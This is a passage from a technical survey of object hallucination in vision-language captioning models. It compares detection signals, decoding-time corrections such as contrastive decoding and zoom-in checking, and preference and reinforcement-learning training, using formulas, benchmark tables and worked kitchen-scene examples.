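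$$H_i=-\sum_{w} p(w)\log p(w)$$

The entropy of the model's next-token distribution is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose the caption so far is "A red kettle on a" and the model gives "stove" a probability of 0.45, "cooker" 0.35 and "table" 0.20. The negative log-likelihood of "stove" is 0.80, and the entropy is 1.05. Both values suggest doubt, although the model is mostly undecided between two names for the same thing. Claim-conditioned probability corrects for this by using a language model to group alternatives with the same meaning. Here it adds the probabilities of "stove" and "cooker", so the claim that the kettle is on a stove has a probability of 0.80. None of these measures helps when the language prior makes the model confident about an object that isn't in the image, such as a microwave in a kitchen scene.

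Attention provides another signal. If $\alpha_{i,j}^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on image token $j$ when the model writes word $i$, the attention on the image in one layer is

$$a_i=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j}\alpha_{i,j}^{(h)}$$

where $H$ is now the number of heads. A method called SVAR treats a low sum as a warning. PAS adds up the attention on earlier words of the caption instead and treats a high sum as a warning.

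A third group of methods compares vectors. Contextual Lens measures the cosine similarity between a word's internal vector and those of the image patches. If no patch is similar to "microwave", the word is suspect. GLSim combines this local similarity with a global one, which compares the word with the last token of the prompt. Internal Confidence applies the logit lens to the patches and checks whether any of them would make the word probable.

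Hoche and colleagues combine uncertainty with image dependence. They run the model with and without the image and measure how much the probabilities for each word change. When they score the whole answer, they give more weight to the uncertainty of words whose probabilities change a lot. They report that this often works better than uncertainty alone. However, it could miss errors that come from the model's prior, because a word like "microwave" gets little weight if the model would write it with or without the photograph.

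### How much word position explains

Invented objects tend to come late in captions, so a detector could do well just by flagging objects mentioned late. Chen and colleagues at Princeton University tested this in October 2026 with captions that six models wrote for 5,000 COCO images. They used CHAIR to label the objects and compared seven detectors with a rule that uses only the position of an object's first mention. The last column of the table is for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

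| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC | Share of score change due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the chosen word | 70.3 | – |
| Entropy | Probabilities of all words | 71.9 | – |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity to patches | 73.2 | 20% |
| Internal Confidence | Logit lens on patches | 76.2 | none |
| GLSim | Similarity to patches and prompt | 79.5 | 67% |
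| PAS | Attention on earlier words | 81.2 | 98% |
| SVAR | Attention on the image | 81.3 | 93% |
| Position alone | Number of preceding tokens | 79.7 | – |

The position rule uses neither the image nor the meaning of the words, yet it scores within 1.6 points of the best method. Dividing the position by the caption's length raises the rule's average score to 80.5. The rule does best on older models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B it scored 83.4, just below the best detector's 84.0, while for Gemma-4-E4B it scored 72.2 and the best detector scored 80.2. So on newer models, some internal signals provide information that position does not.

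A method could score about as well as position without relying on it. To find out, the researchers changed the captions and recomputed the scores for objects in the fifth sentence or later. In one version they deleted all the sentences before the object's own, which moves the word forward but also removes context. In the other they replaced those sentences with general text unrelated to the image, which removes the context but leaves the position about the same. If $D_{\text{delete}}$ and $D_{\text{replace}}$ are the resulting drops in suspicion, the share due to position is roughly

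$$\frac{D_{\text{delete}}-D_{\text{replace}}}{D_{\text{delete}}}$$

Position accounts for 93% of the drop in SVAR's score after deletion. A detector would have the same figure if, for example, its score dropped by 1.0 after deletion and by 0.07 after replacement.

The attention methods probably depend so much on position because image tokens share one set of attention weights with the preceding words. As the caption grows, the image's share tends to fall, whether or not the next object named is in the image. Attention can still be useful, since the HaloProbe classifier benefited from having each head's attention separately.

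### When the position shortcut fails

A detector that relies on the image should fail when the image is blank. Chen and colleagues kept the original captions and labels but computed the signals with a grey image. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the performance of word probability, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below, and that of the two similarity methods fell nearly as far. SVAR and PAS hardly changed. In some of the other models, a method could depend on both position and the image.

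They also asked the models to describe the smallest or least obvious things before the most prominent ones, which moved many invented objects to the beginning of the caption. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the position rule, SVAR and PAS fell to near chance, and the vector-based methods did better. The comparison used mainly objects that appeared in both the usual and the reordered captions, so a different mix of objects can't explain the drop. The effect varied between models.

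How well a detection method works also depends on the kind of hallucination. Chen and colleagues called an error language-based if the model still predicted the same word when given the caption so far and a grey image. All the methods based on attention or internal vectors clearly beat word probability and entropy at detecting these errors, but they had no consistent advantage on errors that depended on the image. A blurred shape that resembles a microwave could mislead the captioning model and the detector in the same way, since both use the same image vectors.

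Combining the signals helps because they fail in different ways. The researchers trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on progressively more signals from LLaVA-1.5-13B. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision, the share of warnings that are correct, over all possible thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.23, because about 23% of the objects are invented.

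| Signals in the classifier | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| Also SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| Also Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| Also Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| Also negative log-likelihood and entropy | 0.71 |

On average, the two attention methods work best by themselves, but they add almost nothing once the classifier has the position. Word probability and entropy add 0.05 even at the end, although they are the two weakest on average. The full combination has an AUROC of 89, compared with 83 for position alone.

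### What users would need to know about a warning

Users can't work out how often a warning is right from an AUROC of 80 or 90 alone, because this also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of faulty sentences and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones. At GPT-5's error rate in HalDec-Bench, 65 of every 1,000 sentences are faulty. The detector would flag 52 of these and 187 correct sentences, so about 22% of its warnings would be right. At ShareGPT4V's error rate, about 59% would be right. To show users how reliable the warnings are, developers would have to report precision and missed errors for the user's captioning model, at the threshold the detector uses.

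A stricter threshold suits purposes such as selecting training data, where most sentences can be discarded. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama-4 rated highest, just 5.0% of those sentences contained errors, although Llama-4's AUROC on these captions was only 67.8. Discarding the other 80% is usually unacceptable when someone needs a description of a photograph.

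If a detector shows probabilities, they should be accurate, so that about 80% of the words it marks with a probability of 0.8 are wrong. The correlation score in SHROOM-Visions doesn't test this, because halving all of a system's probabilities leaves their order, and hence the score, unchanged. *SpanCalib-VLM*, one of the entries, addresses the problem by using a generative model to propose suspicious passages and a separate tagger to assign their probabilities. Its correlation in English was only 0.32, so it still ranked many characters wrongly.

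For detectors that use internal signals, Chen and colleagues recommend comparing every new method with the position rule and checking how much its results depend on the image. Mickus and colleagues suggest also testing on human-written errors, since a large gap between results on these and on model outputs would point to reliance on irrelevant cues. A user would also need results on captions where errors come early and on the kinds of detail that matter for the task, since a detector could reliably find invented furniture but miss wrong numbers.

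## Changing how words are chosen, and checking them against the image

Developers can try to stop a model from describing objects that aren't in the picture, such as a microwave, without retraining the whole model. A program can change the scores of candidate words before the model picks one, or check a finished draft against the picture and revise it. Either approach can make captions more accurate, but it may only make them shorter and vaguer.

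### Visual contrastive decoding

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed running the model twice for each word, once with the real image and once with a copy covered in random noise. With the noisy copy, the model has little to rely on except its language prior. In one example, as noise is added to a photograph of a black banana, "black" becomes less probable and "yellow" and "green" become more probable. A word that scores well even with the noisy copy may therefore come from the language prior rather than the image.

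The method, known as VCD, works on logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. If $\ell(w \mid v)$ is the logit of word $w$ with the real image and $\ell(w \mid v')$ its logit with the noisy copy, the new score is

$$s(w) = (1+a)\,\ell(w \mid v) - a\,\ell(w \mid v')$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the correction. Leng and colleagues use $a = 1$. The table applies this to two candidate words for the example kitchen, with made-up logits.

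| Word | Real image | Noisy copy | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| microwave | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would choose "microwave", even though that word's score hardly depends on the picture. After the subtraction, "kettle" has the highest score because its score does depend on the picture.

Subtraction alone could also promote nonsensical words. If "Tuesday" had a logit of −4 with the real image and −12 with the noisy copy, its new score would be 4, higher than that of "kettle". VCD's plausibility rule prevents this by keeping only words that are at least a tenth as probable as the most probable word, given the real image. "Kettle" is 82% as probable as "microwave", so it stays, while "Tuesday" falls far below the threshold and is removed.

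### When the subtraction makes things worse

VCD assumes that wrong words come from the prior. Suppose instead that a dark, blurred box on the counter looks like a microwave. The noise hides the box, so the logit of "microwave" might be 2.2 with the real image and 0.3 with the noisy copy. Its new score would be 4.1, and its lead over "kettle" would grow. The masking experiments in *Same Attention, Different Truths* suggested that visual errors like this one are more common in LLaVA-1.5 than errors from the prior.

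The method can also replace a correct word with a wrong one. "Stove" is easy to guess in a kitchen, so it might score 3.0 with the photograph and 2.8 without a clear view of it, for a new score of 3.2. If "fireplace" scores 2.4 and 1.2, its new score is 3.6, and the method chooses it instead. *ClearSight* (2025) adds that subtracting the prior makes text less coherent, since the prior also supplies grammar and common sense.

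On yes/no questions, the subtraction also pushes answers towards "yes", which can look like an improvement. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B says "no" more often when the image is noisy, so subtracting those scores favours "yes". On POPE's random questions about COCO images, half the objects were present, but the model said "yes" only 39% of the time. VCD raised this to 46%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about another image collection, GQA, the model already said "yes" too often. VCD raised the rate from 54% to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the question brought gains similar to those of contrastive decoding, although it gives the model no information about the picture.

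### The choice of baseline

Leng and colleagues compared VCD with plain sampling, and part of VCD's advantage comes from the plausibility rule. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA is asked about a cell phone that isn't in the image, and it gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling therefore gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The rule removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", so the answer is always correct. Greedy decoding would also have answered "no", without a second image.

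*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to open-ended descriptions. The table shows the percentage of captions for 500 COCO images that mention an invented object.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
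| Sampling with the plausibility rule alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD includes the plausibility rule, so the second and third rows differ only in the subtraction, and the captions were worse with the subtraction. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with random numbers of similar size, the figure for LLaVA was 51.4%, which is also better than VCD's.

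They also found that the subtraction had raised the scores of 66.5% of the invented object words in LLaVA's captions and 61.1% of the real ones. These percentages overstate how often VCD promotes a wrong word, because they cover only words that ended up in the captions, and a raised score makes a word more likely to end up there. Even so, they provide no evidence that VCD specifically suppresses wrong words.

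### SAFE and the loss of image dependence along a caption

SAFE, a method from September 2026, also compares runs with and without the image, but it uses the difference to measure each word. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, replace the image features with zeros in the second run and compute

$$\Delta_t(w) = \log p(w \mid \text{image, text so far}) - \log p(w \mid \text{text so far})$$

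This is the visual information gain of a single word, with zeros in place of the grey image, so a score of 0.7 again means the image doubles the probability. During beam search, SAFE averages the score over the last five words, converts the average into a number between 0 and 1, and penalises candidates below 0.3. If the conversion is the usual logistic function, this threshold is an average of −0.85, so the penalty affects only text that the image makes less than half as probable, and not words such as "the".

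On 30 COCO images, the average score in LLaVA-1.5's captions fell from 0.39 in the first half of the caption to 0.07 in the second. In Shikra, another model from 2023, it fell from 1.13 to 0.41. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a weakening of visual grounding, but some of the fall would happen even in a perfect caption, because both runs receive the same text so far. Once the caption has mentioned a red kettle, a second mention of "kettle" is probable even without the image, although the first came from the image.

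The score also detects errors poorly. Over all the words in captions of 50 images, it had an AUROC of 0.588, little better than chance. On a set of 100 images, it averaged 0.211 for supported words and 0.185 for invented objects.

SAFE has mixed results as a captioning method. With LLaVA-1.5, it scored 3.55 on MMHal-Bench, compared with 1.69 for the next best method, but none of Zhao and colleagues' other tests showed anything close to a doubling. The MMHal-Bench comparison rests on 96 questions and a single GPT-based judge, which they warn may favour SAFE's more cautious answers.

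Their POPE results are more useful as a comparison of baselines. The table gives F1 on the adversarial questions. ICD and SID are variants of contrastive decoding. ICD adds a misleading instruction instead of noise, and SID keeps only the image tokens that seem least informative. OPERA is a form of beam search that penalises relying too heavily on a few earlier tokens.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Shikra |
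|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 76.3 | 74.6 | 81.3 |
| Beam search | 82.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| OPERA | 82.2 | 72.7 | 77.6 |
| VCD | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| SID | 76.5 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| ICD | 78.2 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| SAFE | 82.5 | 81.4 | 81.0 |

Plain beam search beats every special method in the table, except that SAFE leads it by 0.2 points on LLaVA-1.5. But on the random questions, SAFE, OPERA and ICD all beat beam search with LLaVA. A paper that reported only the first row as its baseline could present SAFE's 81.4 on InstructBLIP as a gain of nearly 7 points, even though it is slightly below beam search's score.

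SAFE lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with an invented object from 56.2% to 53.0%, again compared with beam search. The captions also became 7% shorter, and object recall fell from 76.4% to 74.6%. The number of invented objects per 100 tokens hardly changed, from 16.2 to 16.0. On InstructBLIP, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 42% to 47%. Most of SAFE's small benefit for these models' captions seems to come from making them shorter.

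### Reusing the scores for the first word

Ha, Baek and So (2026), in *First Logit Boosting*, start from the same decline along the caption but need no second run. When the model is about to write its first word, it has processed the image and has no caption text to lean on, and words for visible objects tend to score higher than words for absent ones. The method stores the logits from this step, $\ell_0$, and adds a growing share of them to the scores of later words:

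$$s_t(w) = \ell_t(w) + 0.3\,(1 - e^{-0.05t})\,\ell_0(w)$$

With LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 57.5% to 43.5% on COCO images, while object recall stayed at about 73%. On AMBER, the average caption length barely changed, from 80 to 79 words, so the improvement evidently didn't come just from shorter captions.

Unexpectedly, the method seems to work mainly by changing how sentences begin, and only partly by preserving information from the picture. When Ha and colleagues added only the stored logits of nouns, the share of AMBER captions with an invented object fell from 48.8% to 41.1%. When they added only the logit of "The", it fell to 29.9%, slightly below the full method's 30.7%. A sentence that starts with "The", such as "The kettle is red", usually returns to something the caption has already mentioned, while one that starts with "A" or "There is" tends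 to introduce something new. An invented object followed "the" in 2.0% of cases and "a" in 10.5%.

First Logit Boosting was also compared with a sampling baseline, and it includes the plausibility rule. In tests by Bendre and colleagues on LLaVA, the rule alone removed about 4 points and greedy decoding removed about 7, so these probably explain some but not all of the 14-point drop.

### Intervening on attention heads

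Other methods change the network's internal computation. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (August 2026) combined a small amount of training with a controller that runs during generation. They looked for attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose attention to the image dropped around invented objects. They switched off these candidates one at a time and selected the 32, out of 1,024 heads, that most changed the probability of the invented words.

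The training adds an adapter, a set of small matrices that adjust only those heads while the original weights stay fixed. From pairs of captions for the same image, it learns to prefer a human COCO caption to one in which the model had invented something. The controller then measures $g$, the share of attention that the 32 heads put on the image. If $g$ is below 0.08, it changes the logit of every object word on a list by

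$$10 \times (g - 0.08)$$

At $g = 0.05$ the change is −0.3, which reduces the odds of "microwave" by about a quarter. The table shows results for 400 images that were not used to choose the heads.

| Version | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of object mentions | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61 |
| Controller alone | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62 |
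| Adapter alone | 26.5% | 10.4% | 28 |
| Both | 23.0% | 9.6% | 30 |

The controller doesn't change caption length, so its 6-point reduction can't come from shorter captions. But its effect on the share of invented mentions could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The adapter achieves a larger reduction, and it also halves the length, because COCO captions are short. With both parts, object recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The captions have half the words but still name 90% as many of the listed objects, so they must have lost mostly other content, such as colours, positions and filler, which CHAIR ignores.

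Sandhu and colleagues also tested the methods with three fixed limits on the number of tokens. With a limit of 128, 51.3% of ordinary captions and 21.5% of captions from the combined method had an invented object, but the ordinary captions averaged 84 words and the combined method's averaged 44. Ordinary captions under a limit of 64 tokens are a fairer comparison. They averaged 50 words, and 28.0% had an invented object, which reduces the gap from about 30 points to less than 7. VCD had a higher share of invented mentions than ordinary captions at all three limits.

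The choice of heads matters for the adapter. Training 32 random heads from the same layers in the same way left 40% of captions with an invented object, no better than without an adapter, compared with 10% for the selected heads. The size of the effect is uncertain because this test used 200 other images, and its 10% is far below the 26.5% in the main test. The test also doesn't show that the selected heads help the model use the picture better, since training them may simply shorten the captions.

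A related problem is that the controller may act largely as a penalty on objects mentioned late, because it reacts to low attention, and Zohrabi and colleagues found that attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer. Its word list comes from COCO, as CHAIR's does, so it would do nothing about an invented object that isn't on the list, such as a kettle.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits an attention head's output into a part from image positions and a part from text positions. The split is exact because the output is a weighted sum of value vectors. For each word, the method estimates whether each part raises or lowers the word's probability, rather than using the amount of attention as a signal. If the image part lowers the probability of "microwave" and the text part raises it, the method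 weakens only the text part. The paper reports fewer errors on five benchmarks. However, the split doesn't fully separate image information from text information, because in later layers the vectors at text positions already contain information that earlier layers copied from the image.

Most words in a caption don't need correction. *Hallucination-Aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models* (Suo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises contrastive decoding for adjusting every word, including ones such as "on" and "from". Its method uses a small network to predict, from the first layer's vector, whether a token is risky enough to edit. Because this network is trained on captions ranked by CHAIR, it learns to find the errors that CHAIR can count.

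### Drafting, checking and zooming in

A program that checks a finished draft can use more evidence than one that changes word scores. Suppose the draft is "A red kettle on a stove, next to two white cups and a microwave". The program splits the draft into claims and asks a model about each one. It can also crop the photograph to the counter and enlarge the crop, which gives that area far more image tokens than it had in the full picture. The program deletes the microwave from the draft if the crop doesn't show one, and it can add the word TEA if the crop shows it on a cup.

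How much these deletions help depends on how accurate the checker is. Suppose it catches half of all false claims, roughly the rate at which the models in Wang and Lai's test rejected their own invented objects, and also wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. In a draft with 19 true claims and one false one, deleting the rejected claims raises accuracy from 95% to about 97%, but it removes almost one true claim on average and only half a false one.

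*ZoomCap*, from October 2026, uses the second look mainly to add content. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZoomCap*, designed it to write training captions, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the main model. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a draft from the whole image.
2. Depending on the draft and the type of image, the program searches for background knowledge, reads visible text, or zooms in.
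3. When it zooms, it captions the four quarters of the image, a region with important objects, and areas that the draft doesn't cover. It may divide the most crowded region once more.
4. A model writes down the new details, and the program appends them to the draft.

The last step doesn't remove anything from the draft. If the draft mentions a microwave, the final caption does too, even if no crop shows one. New details also have to be consistent with the draft, so a correct detail that contradicts it may be left out.

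In an ablation measuring the effect on accuracy, Gemini-3.1-Pro compared captions from three versions of ZoomCap with single-pass captions from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model more than ten times larger. A score of 50 means a version's captions were as good as Qwen's.

| Version | Visual accuracy | Coverage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 57.9 | 41.6 | 55.9 |
| With crops and the other visual checks | 53.0 | 62.4 | 53.0 |
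| With background knowledge as well | 58.0 | 69.8 | 74.2 |

Zooming in greatly improved coverage but slightly reduced accuracy. The captions won clearly overall only with background knowledge, which can include the name of a product or landmark that the picture doesn't establish. The SHEEP guidelines would count such a name as an error. More zooming isn't always better. Gemini preferred the version that divided at most one region a second time over the version that divided every region again, by 71 to 29, and also rated it as more accurate.

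Shi and colleagues also had two judge models check individual claims against 250 images. ZoomCap's captions contained 67 claims on average, and 93.8% of those the judges could decide were true. The older ShareGPT4V captions contained 21, with 81.4% true. By these figures, ZoomCap's captions are much more accurate per claim, but because they make more claims, both kinds average about four false claims. The captions also come from different models, so the difference in accuracy can't all be attributed to the checking procedure.

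### What the extra computation costs

Greedy decoding and sampling each need one pass through the language model per word, while VCD needs two. Zhao and colleagues timed several methods on the same set of questions, using three beams for beam search. The last row comes from Shi and colleagues' own system, so only the ratio within each row is comparable.

| Method | Extra work | Average time | Time without it |
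|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | A second pass for each word | 24 s | 11 s (sampling) |
| OPERA | Penalties during beam search | 41 s | 34 s (beam search) |
| SAFE | A second pass for each word in every beam | 78 s | 34 s (beam search) |
| ZoomCap | About eight more model calls per image | 29 s | 4.6 s (one call) |

SAFE's total and average times imply that it was timed on 31 questions, while the other methods were timed on 60, so its ratio is only approximate. First Logit Boosting runs at about the speed of ordinary decoding because it only adds stored numbers. Causal route gating needs one pass and one gradient computation per word.

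ZoomCap runs several calls at once, and would take about 55 seconds if they ran one after another. ScaleCap, an earlier multi-step method, makes about 70 calls and takes about 123 seconds with the same model. A single call to the larger Qwen model takes about 17 seconds and costs nearly as much per image as ZoomCap, $0.0067 compared with $0.0077. Six annotators compared these two options directly on images from the company's own business collection, and gave ZoomCap 81.9% of the overall preference and 71.4% on visual accuracy.

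## Training models to be faithful without saying less

Most of the methods in the last section correct a caption during or after generation. Training can instead change the model so that it makes fewer errors, with no extra work for each caption. The next-token loss is poorly suited to this because it rewards a model for matching a reference caption, including any errors in it. Preference training and reinforcement learning compare whole captions and make the better ones more probable. If the criteria for a better caption ignore omissions, the model learns to say less.

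### Learning from pairs of captions

Preference training uses pairs of captions for the same image, one more faithful than the other. For the kitchen photograph, the better caption $y^+$ might be "A red kettle on a stove, next to two white cups" and the worse one $y^-$ "A red kettle on a stove, next to a microwave". Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common method, compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before the training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

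$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid \mathbf{v})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid \mathbf{v})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid \mathbf{v})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid \mathbf{v})}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. Each fraction is the factor by which training has changed the probability of one caption. Both are 1 at the start, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better caption and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$.

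The words before the first difference add the same amount to both terms and cancel out, so this pair teaches the model only about the cups and the microwave. If the better caption is also much shorter, the model learns to write less, as happened when Sandhu and colleagues used brief COCO captions as the better examples. The loss depends only on relative probability, so it can fall while the better caption becomes less probable, as long as the worse one's probability falls more.

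Early projects relied on human feedback. For LLaVA-RLHF (2023), people chose the better of two answers, and a separate reward model learned to predict their choices. For RLHF-V (2023), annotators corrected the wrong passages in a model's answers, producing pairs that differed mainly in those passages. Krestenitis and colleagues describe two later methods that build pairs automatically. In CyclePref, 11 models caption each image, an image generator makes a new picture from each caption, and a program ranks the captions by how closely these pictures match the original. In RICO, GPT-4o compares the original image with one generated from a caption, then revises the caption. The first version and the revision form a pair.

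These pairs don't change during training. As the model improves, its own errors may no longer resemble the ones in the pairs.

### Group-relative optimisation

Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring captions that the current model has just written. Recent captioning work mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each image, the model samples a group of $n$ captions, often eight, and each receives a reward $R_i$. A caption's advantage is its distance from the group's mean reward $\bar{R}$, measured in standard deviations $s_R$:

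$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

Suppose the model writes four captions of the kitchen, and a text-only model tries to answer five questions from each. The questions ask what is on the stove, what colour the kettle is, how many cups there are, what colour they are, and what is printed on one of them. The table compares this reward with each caption's precision.

| Caption | Questions answered | Advantage | Precision | Advantage |
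|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A red kettle on a stove, next to two cups, one with the word TEA" | 0.8 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| "A red kettle on a stove, next to two cups" | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| "A red kettle on a stove, next to two cups and a microwave" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.75 | −1.73 |
| "A red kettle on a stove" | 0.4 | −1.41 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The question reward has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Training with this reward makes the first caption more probable and the last one less probable, but it treats the second and third alike, even though the third mentions a microwave that is not in the image. Precision penalises the microwave, but it rewards the shortest caption as much as the most complete one.

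The loss turns advantages into changes in the model:

$$L_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr) + \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\rho_i$ is the caption's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clipping removes any incentive to change this probability by more than about 20% in one round. The last term, which some projects leave out, penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

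The methods differ mainly in what they reward. Krestenitis and colleagues reward a caption if an image generated from it resembles the original, so they need images but no reference captions. After Qwen2.5-VL-3B was trained on about 83,000 COCO images, its object coverage on the CompreCap benchmark rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, and its MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.78 to 4.09 out of 6.

### Questions and rubrics

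*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the question reward, and the table uses a small version of it. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 75,000 photographs, charts and documents. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote multiple-choice questions about each image, and a filter kept only those that a smaller model answered correctly with the image and wrongly without it. The text-only reader received the options in random order, so a bias toward the first option couldn't affect the reward. Another model then answered benchmark questions using the captions. It did 8.4% better on average with the trained model's captions than with the base model's, and about as well as with captions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

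The model that reads the caption never receives the picture, so a false statement lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer. *SafeCap* (2026), which also uses a text-only model that works from captions, acknowledges that such a reward cannot by itself identify factual errors.

In *RubiCap*, Huang and colleagues replace the questions with a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria written for each image. Five VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, caption the image, and anything that at least three of them mention counts as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro then looks for places where the student's caption falls short of this consensus and writes a criterion for each. A criterion has a weight $w_m$ of 3 for critical failures such as hallucinations, 2 for important gaps and 1 for minor flaws. If $y_m$ is 1 when a new caption meets criterion $m$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

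$$G = \frac{\sum_m w_m y_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

If the student's caption invents a microwave and omits the word TEA, the rubric might have a criterion of weight 3 for the microwave and one of weight 2 for the word. A new caption that drops the microwave but still omits the word scores 3/5. The judge is a text-only model, so a newly invented detail that no criterion covers doesn't lower the score.

Huang and colleagues trained models with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 50,000 images from either PixMo-Cap or DenseFusion. They evaluated them with CapArena, in which a judge model chooses the better of two captions. The 7B model's win rate against its base model was 20.8 points above an even split after training on PixMo-Cap and 14.4 points above after training on DenseFusion. In a blind ranking, it also had the lowest penalty for hallucination, lower than models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

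### Claim differences checked against the image

*ClaimDiff-RL* gives the judge the image, the model's caption and a reference caption. The judge lists the differences between the captions, checks each against the image, and records which caption is wrong, in what way and how seriously. It uses the reference only to decide what to check, so it doesn't penalise a correct detail that the reference lacks.

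The default weights for minor, medium and major errors are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ the weighted errors in the model's caption, $E_B$ those in the reference, and $w_{\max}$ the largest weight. There are two versions of the reward:

$$R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{w_{\max} D} \qquad R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2\,w_{\max} D}$$

Suppose the judge finds four differences. They include two errors in the model's caption, which mentions a microwave that isn't there (1.6) and omits the word TEA (1.25), and one in the reference, which omits the cups' colour (1.25). Then $R_{\text{actor}}$ is 0.55 and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 0.375. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, because a perfect score would favour captions too vague to contradict anything.

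The base model, Qwen3-VL-32B, was first trained to imitate Gemini 3 Pro's captions of 2 million images, then trained by reinforcement learning on 10,000 of them. The table gives the average score on CAPability, CAPability's object-count score, and the average score on five benchmarks with questions about images.

| Training | CAPability | Counts | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-VL-32B) | 69.0 | 43.5 | 66.9 |
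| Gemini captions only | 69.5 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| Then relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 | 63.5 |
| Then actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 | 60.7 |
| Then one overall mark, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 61.3 |
| Then one overall mark, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 60.1 |

The model answered questions less accurately after it was trained to imitate captions, and reinforcement learning recovered only part of the loss. Applying the actor-only reward directly to the original model slightly raised its average on image questions, to 67.5, so the imitation stage caused the loss.

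How cautious the model becomes depends on the severity weights. On 160 images with human reference captions, the relative reward with equal weights led to 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 omissions per caption. The default weights led to 1.60 and 0.76, and weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 led to 1.32 and 0.92. Each reduction in hallucinations brought a smaller increase in omissions, so total errors fell from 2.67 to 2.24 per caption.

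It is unclear how much the image check contributes. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used a judge that was given both the image and a reference caption, and training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's factuality score from 76.3 to 81.5. The score still reached 81.4 when the judge was not given the image, but stayed at 76.3 when it was not given the reference caption. A judge may overlook many errors unless it has a second caption to compare against. *ClaimDiff-RL* supports this explanation. On the same captions, its judge found 1.52 hallucinations per caption with a human reference and only 0.97 without one.

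### Combining accuracy, coverage and readable text

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) rewards captions for precision, recall and writing quality at once. Precision is the share of the caption's claims that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the picture. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the caption covers. The writing reward is for clarity, fluency and coherence, and it drops to zero if the caption is much shorter or longer than the reference.

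Adding the rewards before computing advantages would hide differences between captions. A caption with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 has the same sum as one with 0.6 for both, and so would receive the same advantage. Ye and colleagues instead compute an advantage for each reward $k$ and add those:

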